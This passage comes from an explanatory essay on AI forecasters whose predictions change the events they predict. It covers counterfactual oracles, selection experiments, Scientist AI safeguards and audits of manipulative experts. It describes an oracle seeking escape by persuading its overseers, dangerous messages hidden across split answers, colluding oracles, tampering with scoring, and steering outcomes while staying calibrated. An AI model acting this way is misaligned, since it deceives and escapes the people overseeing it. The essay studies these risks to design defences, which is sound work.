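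Joint scoring also does not protect against an expert who can act on the world directly. If everyone expects Bob to win an election, one expert could forecast a win for Alice and bribe Bob to withdraw. The expert would gain because her rivals were wrong. Hudson accepts this point but notes that, by default, a predictive AI model can influence the world only through its predictions.

### Does joint scoring avoid specifying what people value?

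Hudson thinks the main advantage of making experts compete, rather than paying them in shares, is that nobody has to put a value on every possible outcome. Caspar Oesterheld, who developed the theory of share-based payment with Conitzer, questioned this when Hudson and colleagues presented an early version of the idea. He pointed out that two experts, even with different information, can instead divide the work as described earlier, with one paid in shares for a recommendation and the other scored for accuracy.

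Oesterheld also argued that share-based payment doesn't require the decision-maker to list all her values in advance, since she can wait and value just the outcome that occurs. Joint scoring doesn't require her to value even that outcome, but she has to compare entire probability distributions, which may be harder. He worried that experts would look for options whose distributions seem attractive to a human reader, rather than options that are good.

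Hudson and colleagues replied that it is safer for a person to choose, knowing the likely outcomes, than to let a formula choose for her. Oesterheld answered that she can do this under either method. This seems right, so the remaining difference is in how she rewards the experts. Hudson's later account warns that if an AI system's reward depends on a person's reported satisfaction, the system has a reason to bribe or threaten her. Joint scoring doesn't need such a report, only a record of what happened.

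Joint scoring also works for a wider range of preferences. The hospital that would rather toss a coin than choose between two patients can't get an expert working alone to recommend the coin toss. Under joint scoring, experts with the same knowledge would describe each option honestly, and the hospital could choose the coin toss itself. But Oesterheld's division of work may be better for a company that can measure its profit reliably and whose advisers know different things.

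### Published forecasts

Hudson also applies joint scoring to forecasts that change people's behaviour. The designer names one expert in advance to publish her forecast. The others read it and then submit their own, which stay hidden until the outcome is known. In the earlier example with a single fixed point at 30%, an expert working alone did best by publishing 15%, which made the true chance 25.5%. If she publishes 15% now, a rival can submit 25.5% and gain 0.011 at her expense. She avoids this loss by publishing 30%.

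Hudson proves that if fixed points exist, all the experts forecast the same one in every equilibrium. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all earn the experts zero, so they have no reason to prefer the more predictable outcomes, but also no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. The order of the reports matters too. If the designer instead chooses at random whose forecast to publish, a fixed point may not be an equilibrium.

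## Scoring only the forecasts that nobody saw

The remedies so far change the reward for a forecast. Another approach is to score a forecast only if nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed this for oracles, which are question-answering AI systems. They make the worst-case assumption that the system has the goal of escaping and can find an answer that would persuade people to release it.

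Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

1. The expert gives its answer to a sealed computer.
2. A random device, which the expert can't predict or influence, decides whether to hide the answer. Suppose it does so one time in ten.
3. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer.
4. Otherwise, the expert gets zero and its task ends. Only then do people read the answer.

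### Forecasting a world without the forecast

The expert's reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is its answer, F is the quantity in question and S is a proper scoring rule. I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

In an earlier example, publishing a forecast p made the true chance of an event 0.3 + 0.3(p − 0.3). An expert scored on its published forecast did best by saying 15%, although only 30% would have been correct. Suppose now that the chance is 40% if nobody publishes anything. Under the Brier score, a counterfactual oracle that answers o expects

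−0.1 × [(o − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6].

A hidden answer can't change the event, so it affects the score only through the squared error. The expert expects a score of −0.024 from saying 40% and −0.030 from saying 15%, so steering no longer improves the expected score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram of two parallel worlds, where the world in which people read the answer doesn't affect the reward.

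But when people read the forecast of 40%, the true chance falls to 33%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of gap when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network correctly predicted that one company would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, but the company earned 7.8 when the forecast was seen. The network's error fell to zero in the rounds where its forecast was hidden, but not in the others.

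### A short list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the expert to a short list of answers that the designer considers safe, or in the extreme case to yes or no. For example, the expert might name which of eleven stocks will do best next week. It scores 1 if that stock comes first, 0 if it comes last and proportionate amounts in between.

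The list makes it hard to hide a dangerous message in the answer, but naming a stock may still push its price up. The design therefore suits questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. It works worst when the expert can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Splitting a long answer between experts can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose a designer trusts any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but needs to choose among 1,024. Two experts could supply 5 bits each, but together they could also produce a dangerous 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting only if the designer can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Each expert must also care only about its current answer, or it could spread a harmful message over several answers.

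### Four designs on the same problem

Armstrong later compared these designs with two others in a simulation. The simulated expert forecasts a number between −5 and 5, and the published forecast affects both the average outcome and how much the outcome varies. The penalty is the squared error, so the expected penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome, plus the outcome's variance.

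| Published forecast | Average outcome | Variance | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| −2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The honest fixed points are −2 and 4. The forecast of 2.5 also always comes true, but only because Armstrong made it stand for cheating, such as hacking the measurement or tricking the people involved.

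In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, an ordinary predictor, which reports the average of all past outcomes without accounting for its own influence, ended up at 4, the fixed point with the much larger penalty. In the remaining runs, it drifted down to the limit of −5, where its expected penalty was 9. It can't settle at −2 because a forecast slightly above or below −2 produces an outcome twice as far from −2 in the same direction.

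The low-bandwidth oracle could choose only from eleven whole numbers. It tried them all and kept the one with the lowest average penalty. Because −2 and −3 both have an expected penalty of 1, it chose −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the rest. Limiting it to whole numbers kept it away from 2.5, but half the time it settled on a false forecast.

An expert that could report tenths found 2.5 and cheated from then on. Without that possibility, it would have chosen −2.5, which is wrong by half a unit but removes all the noise.

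For the counterfactual oracle, the device hid one answer in ten and published 0 in its place. The oracle used the same averaging method as the ordinary predictor, but only on data from these hidden rounds. Publishing 0 leads to an average outcome of 1, so the oracle learned to report 1. When people read its forecast, it was off by 1 on average. The oracle could not improve its score by manipulating the outcome, because the public saw 0 in every scored round, whatever the oracle reported.

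### Would an ordinary predictor do?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Armstrong whether the special reward was necessary. An ordinary predictor retrained on past data doesn't choose fixed points based on how well they score. Armstrong at first largely agreed that such a predictor would avoid the worst manipulation.

His objection was that the predictor learns the wrong explanation for why its forecasts come true. Suppose outcomes can settle near 0.7 or −0.7, depending on the forecast, and that by chance the early outcomes are positive at even hours and negative at odd ones. The predictor may attribute this difference to the hour. It then forecasts 0.7 at even hours and −0.7 at odd ones, and each forecast comes true, which reinforces the mistake. Armstrong later became more pessimistic and concluded that such a predictor could also learn to manipulate people by gradual steps.

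Christiano has also asked why settling at a fixed point would be bad. Armstrong's essay *Predicting perverse donors* imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor then gives £1 less than the prediction, so the only correct prediction is zero, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. Neither prediction depends on what the donor had meant to give. A counterfactual oracle would say £1,000,000, and the first donor would then give £999,999.

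Armstrong eventually concluded that the method needs the hidden rounds but not the reward. A designer can add a marker to the predictor's data whenever the device hides an answer, and always ask for the most likely outcome if the marker comes next. Comparing this forecast with the predictor's forecast without the marker also gives a rough measure of how much events would change if someone read the answer.

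Christiano had proposed something similar in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system answers, the designer decides at random which cases to use for training. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't behave well only in training. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes Armstrong's design as essentially this method, with the added condition that the system's answer must not influence the outcome used to grade it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), goes further by ruling out any training feedback from the answers people use, which the next section discusses.

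The AI researcher Alex Turner objected to Dai that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable enough system might tamper with it. Christiano replied that ordinary training doesn't favour such tampering, and that the real question is what kind of system training produces. Dai came to think that the designer needs a rather unnatural kind of system, which tries to match the recorded outcome while acting as if it had no influence over that outcome.

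### Questions that suit the method

A forecast of a world without advice is most useful as a warning. In the Covid example, suppose policymakers do nothing unless a forecast warns them. The expert then forecasts a wave, and they prevent it by imposing distancing. The forecast doesn't come true, which is the outcome that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) recommends aiming for when asking about future risks. But policymakers can't learn from the forecast whether distancing will be enough. The expert also has no reason to foresee a disaster that would destroy the scoring system, because nothing would then score its answer.

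The method also suits work that stays useful once someone has read it, such as a mathematical proof. In 2019 Armstrong offered prizes for good questions to put to either kind of oracle. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* says the best questions for the counterfactual oracle ask what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. Dai won a prize for such ideas, including asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI alignment forum. If the device hides the answer, the researchers write their posts as usual and software compares them with the prediction.

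Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking about an option, such as whether a medical treatment will work, is informative only if someone tries that option when the device hides the answer. In the television example, the broadcaster could toss a coin to choose the show in hidden rounds and follow the forecasts in the others. If the device hides one answer in ten, A airs 95% of the time. An expert who reports 20% for A instead of 50% loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.0045 on average and gains nothing, since the report doesn't affect the coin. If the broadcaster used her own judgement instead of a coin, the forecasts could have the same bias as those in the audit example.

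Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a forecast scored this way describes the wrong world for anyone whose beliefs affect the outcome, because once they have read it, they are no longer in the world where nobody did. He proposes publishing a set of probabilities instead, chosen by a fixed rule so that the expert has no choice among fixed points. Under this rule, the expert reports the smallest set that meets two conditions. Whatever part of the set readers adopt as their belief, the resulting true chance must lie in the set, and every number in the set must be the true chance that results from some such belief or from having no forecast at all.

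When the answer must be a range, this rule produces one that runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. This holds if people react smoothly and in the direction of the forecast, and if a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the individual numbers in it would. In the bank-run example, a 15% chance with no forecast gives a range of 10% to 15%, and a 70% chance gives 70% to 90%.

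Both answers remain correct after publication, but the second could help ruin the bank. A variant that treats all fixed points alike would give 10% to 90% in either case, a range too wide to be of much use to depositors. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate people's reactions to the many answers nobody has published.

### The price of hidden rounds

A company that requests forty forecasts a year and hides one in ten gets four scored forecasts a year. If it hides one in a hundred, it waits two and a half years for each. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein note that this makes training slow and expensive and wastes information from the forecasts that aren't hidden. Training first on historical data would help, but the expert's forecasts couldn't have affected those outcomes, so the data can't show how the expert will behave when its forecasts can affect what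 happens.

Hiding a forecast may also be unacceptable when the stakes are high. A hospital could hardly withhold one in ten warnings about patients in danger. If it exempted urgent cases from hiding, it would never score the expert on the cases where accuracy matters most.

Some later proposals avoid this drawback by only imagining the hidden rounds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* places them in the model the system uses for planning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming someone deletes the answer immediately, while a second copy of the system checks whether the answer would be safe to reveal. But an imagined round has no real outcome to score the forecast against. If the imagined situation contradicts everything in the training data, any probability may seem as good as another.

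### Asking again, or asking someone else

When the device hides the answer to an important question, people will want to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid repeat questions. Suppose a company keeps asking until it can read an answer. Every hidden answer is then followed by one that people read, so if the expert always says x, the true chance after a hidden answer is 0.3 + 0.3(x − 0.3). The only correct answer is the fixed point of 30%, and hiding answers has achieved nothing. Hudson and Treutlein warn that rephrased or related questions can have the same effect.

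They also describe two companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about computer-chip prices. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but people probably read the other's. In the numerical example, suppose each company's device independently hides one answer in ten, and the public reacts in the same way to either company's forecast. If both oracles say x, the chance of the event when one company's answer is hidden is

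0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × [0.3 + 0.3(x − 0.3)].

This equals x when x is about 31.4%, close to the fixed point and far from the 40% that a single oracle would report. In the bank-run example, the two oracles could settle near a forecast that ruins the bank, even though neither gains by causing a run. A commenter on Dai's post suggests that the companies could share one random device that hides all their answers at once. The oracles would then report 40% again, but rivals would have to cooperate, and other public forecasts would still influence the scored rounds.

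Hudson and Treutlein suggest publishing the forecast of a simple, fixed model whenever the device hides the expert's answer. People then have less reason to look elsewhere, and the expert forecasts a world more like the real one. If the simple model's forecast were 35%, the expert would report 31.5%. The designer must choose the simple model, because an expert that could influence the choice could again steer the outcome.

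Another danger, which Armstrong has acknowledged, is that two oracles that reason about each other could cooperate, each using the answers people read to raise the other's score in the other's hidden rounds. Neither would gain directly from helping, so this requires each oracle to treat its choice as linked to the other's.

One entrant in *Contest*, Armstrong's announcement of the prizes, suggested asking an oracle for the message that people a week from now would most want to send back, but then saw a risk. If a hostile AI took control during a week when the answer was hidden, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would reproduce it in the weeks when people read the answer. Overlapping forecasts could relay such a message from much further in the future. The entrant later accepted a partial remedy in which people would stop using such oracles for N days after hiding an answer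 about the next N days, with insurance to cover the cost of the pause. This would prevent the relay, but a hostile AI that arose within those N days could still write the message.

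## Training an AI predictor without feedback from its own effects

Training a model on past events takes far fewer resources than hiding some of its answers, and it also gives developers outcomes that the model's forecasts can't have affected. A model that forecasts last year's elections from the news of the time can't change who won, so training doesn't reward it for steering outcomes. But training on past events doesn't establish how the model will behave once people act on its forecasts.

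Even when forecasts affect events, the usual method of training neural networks, *gradient descent*, doesn't directly reward steering. After a forecast, developers calculate which small changes to the network would have lowered the penalty, and they make those changes. The calculation treats the outcome as fixed. In the earlier example where the only correct forecast is 30%, training therefore settles on 30%, although a slightly lower forecast would score better by making the event less likely.

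### How a model could learn to steer anyway

Hudson lists four ways in which a model could still come to exploit its influence:

- The model may search through possible answers and pick the one with the best expected score. Developers can build in this search, or the model can learn it.
- Something other than gradient descent may select among whole models. A developer might keep whichever version performs best, or customers might abandon forecasters with poor records.
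- A model trained only on historical data may generalise badly when it moves to a setting where it knows that it can influence events.
- Developers may come to build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent, which might not treat outcomes as fixed.

Selecting models by their scores can favour steering even if nobody intends it. In the same example, suppose a developer tests two models on many similar events, one that publishes 30% and one that publishes 15%, and keeps the one with the lower average Brier penalty. The expected penalties are again 0.210 and 0.201. Chance would hide this small gap at first. If the events are independent, each model needs about 6,000 forecasts before the gap is twice its standard error. A service that answers 500 questions a day would make that many in under two weeks.

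### Experiments with selection among models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested selection on small learning programs. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if a program behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* if the program would learn to act on it with enough training.

In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Each is zero on average, so the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

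With plain gradient descent, the programs almost never used this trick. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best-scoring fifth periodically replace the worst-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned the trick, although each program still learned by gradient descent and was scored the same way. A program that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier rounds afterwards, so it was less likely to be replaced.

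In the second test, a program plays a game against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the programs to count only the current reward, so the programs should have defected. They did so with plain training, but they often cooperated with selection.

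This happened even when selection took place after every round and so couldn't directly reward long-term planning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperation because of a correlation. A program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so its current reward tends to be higher. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move from experience, could make the same mistake without any selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

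As a remedy, the researchers moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that the easier rounds created by one program went to another. This *context swapping* brought failures close to the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a small population with very frequent selection, where programs still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service where a small network learned to predict clicks. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked the articles came back less often. Adding selection among 20 networks made accuracy rise faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, selection increased these changes only among networks more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker predictors couldn't find the opportunity to gain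 accuracy by changing users.

The researchers put an opportunity to steer in each of these environments and used tiny networks, so the results don't indicate how often real systems would find such an opportunity. They do show that a developer can change what a model learns to exploit without changing how it is scored.

### How developers train AI forecasters

Much of the work on AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026 uses questions with known answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewards a language model with the negative Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses about 50,000 training questions, along with 2,000 resolved ones from Metaculus. For open-ended questions, it adds a bonus for naming the right answer, because the Brier score gives little guidance when the model's confidence is low. The model can earn this bonus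 more easily on predictable events, which does no harm as long as the model can't affect them.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the model to find its own evidence. It uses 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket and asks for forecasts on several dates before each event resolved. On each date, the model can search only news articles available by then. Training lowered the model's Brier penalty, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626 on later events. The researchers also chose among versions of the model using events that had already closed, so the model's influence on events couldn't affect that choice.

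A model trained to predict past events may already have read what happened. For this reason, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing models on questions that were still open during training. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, go further and train models on open questions. Each evening, their system collects questions whose answers should be known the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, and keeps about 500. The following evening, it looks up the answers and uses them to update the model. Three models trained this way became more accurate over successive rounds.

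Training on open questions doesn't by itself reward a model for steering outcomes, since no forecast can change the temperature in Dallas. But it removes the guarantee, which past events provide, that forecasts can't affect the answers. If such a system covered bank runs and the public read its forecasts before the outcomes were known, the model would be learning from outcomes it had helped cause.

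Whether it then learned to steer events would depend on how training compared its answers. Ye and colleagues, like several other groups, use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. All the answers are scored against the same outcome, so the event's unpredictability affects them equally and cancels out of the comparison, as it does under joint scoring. In the example with the fixed point at 30%, the system's predictions would settle at about 30% under this kind of training, even if it published one of the answers. If it instead published each answer about a separate event, and training compared scores across events, its predictions would drift towards 15%.

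Standard GRPO also divides the differences in score by the spread of scores in the group, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can undo the effect of a strictly proper rule. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model's forecasts are all close to that. Their Brier scores differ less from one another if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the division gives more weight to the cases where it happens. Training then pushes the forecast towards about 84%, and this target moves higher as the forecast rises. Ye and colleagues leave out the division for this reason. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%, and the division may be one cause.

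### What past events leave open

Training on past events doesn't test how a model will behave once its forecasts have effects, so models that do equally well in training can behave very differently after release. Suppose again that an event has a 40% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. Three models with identical records on past events could give different forecasts. One might predict 40%, which is correct only if the forecast isn't published. Another might predict 30%, which is correct after publication, and a third might predict 15%, which has the best expected score.

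Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor *consequence-blind* if it chooses its forecast without taking the forecast's effects into account. They consider this ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train for it. Even a consequence-blind predictor could have information that some AI system will publish a forecast about a possible bank run, but not identify that system as itself. It would then have to predict that forecast, which depends on the system's own prediction of the forecast, and so on. It might end up at any of the fixed points, including the one in which the bank fails.

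Hudson and Treutlein also want predictors to be *myopic*, choosing each forecast only for its own accuracy. Otherwise, a predictor might accept a poor score today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict, as the programs that learned the trick with the two numbers did. They think many training methods may produce myopic predictors by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

### Training on a fixed record

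Bengio and colleagues try to keep such incentives out of training. In their proposed system, *Scientist AI*, a neural network estimates probabilities, and separate software decides what to publish. The network is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follows from a fixed starting belief and a fixed dataset, so nothing that happens after release can change its target.

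The dataset has to distinguish facts from claims, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human goals. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as observed facts. Most other text is recorded as something someone said. For example, an article claiming that the Earth is flat would be evidence about its author, and the network would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true.

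The main requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which means that no part of the training process may favour a network because of what its published forecasts would cause. This applies to the score, the updates and the choice among versions. A developer therefore can't keep a version because it had the lowest error after release, which is the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied. Later outcomes can go into a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

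Training on resolved questions, as Ye and colleagues do, seems to meet the basic requirement, since the score depends only on recorded outcomes. But the requirement covers only what developers do. If customers keep buying from whichever forecaster has the best live record, they may still favor forecasters that steer outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically, using symmetry between futures that were equally likely beforehand. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling, and a predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is left of 5 and 25% whenever it is right of 5.

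A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this. If it predicts 75% at position −3, it must predict 25% at position 3, which pushes the marker away from 5. But it can still steer the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The ideal posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained network almost never does, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process to be symmetric.

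### Choosing a fixed point in the open

Scientist AI deals with self-fulfilling forecasts by having the network estimate how likely a bank run would be if the system published a particular number, rather than just how likely a run is. The network must treat that number as an *intervention*, meaning a value set from outside. When a well-informed analyst forecasts a run, readers may infer that the bank has made bad loans. Depositors may panic at a published forecast that the software has set to 90%, but that number is no evidence about the loans.

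In the bank-run example, the correct forecast is 10% if the system publishes 10%, 47.6% if it publishes 50%, and 90% if it publishes 90%. The software, which Bengio and colleagues call the *Scaffold*, searches for forecasts that would still be correct after publication and finds 10%, 60% and 90%. It then chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. One acceptable criterion is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which here would be 10%.

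If no forecast would be correct, the Scaffold can publish the one with the smallest error. In the Covid example, where a forecast above 50% triggers distancing and prevents the wave, it would publish 50%, which is still wrong by 50 points.

A further check, the *Guardrail*, withholds a forecast if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, compared with giving no answer. Designers therefore still have to decide which outcomes are bad, as they do with an asymmetric scoring rule. But here their judgement goes into rules that other people can inspect, and it doesn't affect how the network is trained.

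### The safety bound and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if using it, even with the Guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. To bound the probability that training produces such a network, they group networks by their training penalty, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. They prove that this probability is at most the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share of any group.

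For example, if the largest share were one in a billion and training could increase it at most a thousandfold, the probability would be no more than one in a million. The result is reassuring only if both numbers are small enough.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of these errors.

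They also argue that training won't increase the share much, because it contains no signal pointing towards dangerous networks. Researchers can't calculate either number in practice. They could disprove a claim that the share is small by finding many dangerous networks with similar penalties, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the claim.

The theorem uses the ideal posterior to assess danger, so it may miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or interactions between several such systems. The wider safety argument also assumes that many individually acceptable forecasts won't together cause serious harm.

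Much of the system exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues don't give an algorithm for separating facts from claims, and calculating the exact posterior is generally infeasible. Their design also starts with an untrained network, whereas current AI forecasters start from language models already trained on human text. They suggest that experiments with an existing language model, retrained on suitably labelled data, could give some early evidence.

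### Reporting a set of forecasts

Heitzig proposes replacing the Scaffold's choice among fixed points with the rule from the previous section, which gives a single set of probabilities that stays correct whichever part of it readers adopt. The network would only predict how people would react to each possible report, and a separate calculation would find the set. Developers could then train the network for accuracy alone, as long as no training signal depended on which set the calculation found.

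Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if reported. Asking for the smallest set that contains the resulting chance of success doesn't give a single answer, because 10% alone and 90% alone both qualify. His stricter rule does give one. It starts with the chance of success if the system reports nothing, which is 40%. It then adds the chance that would result from reporting 40%, then the chances that would result from reporting any combination of the numbers found so far, and continues in this way.

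In Heitzig's simulation, ambiguous answers unsettle the founder and pull her chance of success towards 40%. The resulting set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because repeated forecasting starting from 40% leads down to 10%. A variant that includes every fixed point gives a range from 10% to 90%. If the founder reads that range, her actual chance of success is about 41%.

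This leaves the AI system nothing to choose, but designers must still choose between the two versions of the rule. They also can no longer favor a safer outcome. In the earlier bank run example, Heitzig's main rule reports a 70% to 90% chance of a run, while a Scaffold that selects the least harmful fixed point would publish 10%.

### Could a model steer without training to do so?

A capable model may discover self-fulfilling forecasts without any training examples of them. It could read about bank runs, or infer that depositors will react to its forecast. It might then choose its answers for their effects, even though training never rewarded it for this. The usual reply is that being able to recognise an opportunity doesn't give a model a reason to use it, and that training on fixed outcomes doesn't favour models that would.

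As the reply says, such training doesn't push a model towards steering, but it doesn't push it away from steering either. Developers can't tell from the training record whether a model has learned to state the true probability or to get the best score. The next section discusses some evidence of score-seeking in current models. The risk is greater for a model that considers many possible answers before giving one, since it could compare their expected scores.

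Even a model that isn't optimizing its score has to output one of the three correct forecasts of the bank run, and the data on past events doesn't favor any of them. The argument that harmful errors are rare doesn't apply here, because a forecast of 90% would be correct.

Separating the network from the Scaffold does help. The network is asked questions such as what would happen if the system published 50%. Each question has one correct answer, so the network has no fixed point to choose. It could influence the Scaffold's choice only by answering incorrectly, which the training objective penalises.

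The system's predictions of how people would react to each possible forecast are hard to check, because it publishes only one forecast at a time and its predictions about the others remain untested. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which published forecasts affect the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. The network could then learn how forecasts influence events without being rewarded for using that influence. It would still have to apply what it learned to real events such as bank runs, where people may react differently.

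## Checking whether an expert is manipulating the choice

The expert's record, which a suspicious decision-maker will probably check first, would not reveal the manipulation in the television example. The expert gets show B on air by reporting 20% for show A, but her forecasts for the shows that air are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events she calls 25% likely happen 25% of the time. A record of 1,000 such decisions would only confirm this calibration more precisely.

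The manipulator's average Brier penalty is also lower than an honest expert's, so a broadcaster who tried both experts on similar decisions and kept the one with the better score would keep the manipulator. The only figure that looks bad is the broadcaster's success rate, which is 25% instead of 50%, and the broadcaster might blame that on a weak set of shows.

Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every option that has some chance of being taken, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the options that have no chance. The manipulator's forecasts are observationally correct, and results can test only that. The broadcaster can check the manipulator's forecast for A only by giving A a chance of airing.

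### Trying what the expert advised against

A decision-maker can audit an expert as follows:

1. After the expert reports, a random device selects a small share of decisions. The expert can't predict which.
2. In those decisions, the decision-maker takes an option that the forecasts would have led her to reject.
3. She compares the forecasts for these options with the results.
4. In another random share of cases, she decides without reading the forecasts, and later compares how well those cases turned out with the rest.
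5. She checks whether the options the expert favours are unusually predictable.

Suppose the broadcaster faces 1,000 decisions like the one in the television example and airs the rejected show, A, in 10% of them. A then airs about 100 times and succeeds about 50 times, although the expert forecast 20 successes. The standard error, which measures how much the observed frequency typically varies by chance, is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The 30-point gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is six times the standard error, so the trials refute the forecast.

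| Share of decisions used for trials | Trials of A | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error | Successes lost if the expert is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 points | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 points | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 5 points | 6 | 25 |

Ten trials often give an unclear result. If A's true chance of success were 20%, it would succeed five or more times only about 3% of the time, so five successes would be fairly strong evidence against the expert. But even if A's true chance were 50%, it would succeed fewer than five times in 38% of such audits.

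The last column shows how the audit changes the number of successes on average. Each trial loses a quarter of a success if the expert is honest, because it replaces A with B, and gains a quarter if the expert is the manipulator, because it replaces B with A.

The expert can't avoid detection by telling a much smaller lie, because she has to predict a chance below 25% for A to get B on air. Smaller lies are enough when the options are closer. If the shows have a 50% and a 45% chance of success, she needs to understate the better one by only a little over five points, and the broadcaster needs about 400 trials before a five-point gap is twice the standard error. But each of these lies lowers the chance of success by only five percentage points.

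Most organisations don't face the same choice 1,000 times, but they can combine trials of different decisions. For each trial, they count a success as 1 or a failure as 0 and subtract the forecast probability, then average the differences. If the forecasts are right, the average should be close to zero, and with 100 independent trials its standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

The broadcaster can test whether the advice helps by deciding some randomly chosen cases without it. Suppose she decides those cases by tossing a coin, and 37.5% of the shows succeed. An honest expert's advice would raise the success rate to 50%, while the manipulator's lowers it to 25%. She could also use her own judgement in those cases instead of a coin.

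Even with an audit, the expert scores better by understating A unless the broadcaster also divides each score by the option's chance of being taken. Without that correction, the audit deters her only if she expects to lose her job or her fee when the broadcaster finds out.

### Honest mistakes with the same result

Rejected options can do better than forecast even if the expert is honest. Suppose two shows each have a 50% chance of success, and an imprecise expert reports either 40% or 60% for each at random. The show with the higher forecast airs. This rule favours shows she has overrated, so her forecasts average 55% for the shows that air and 45% for those that don't. In an audit, the rejected shows would beat their forecasts by five percentage points on average.

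However, the shows that air would also fall five points short of their forecasts. A manipulator facing the max rule has no reason to misstate the chances of the show that airs. Large errors about rejected shows are therefore more suspicious when the forecasts for chosen shows are accurate than when both are wrong.

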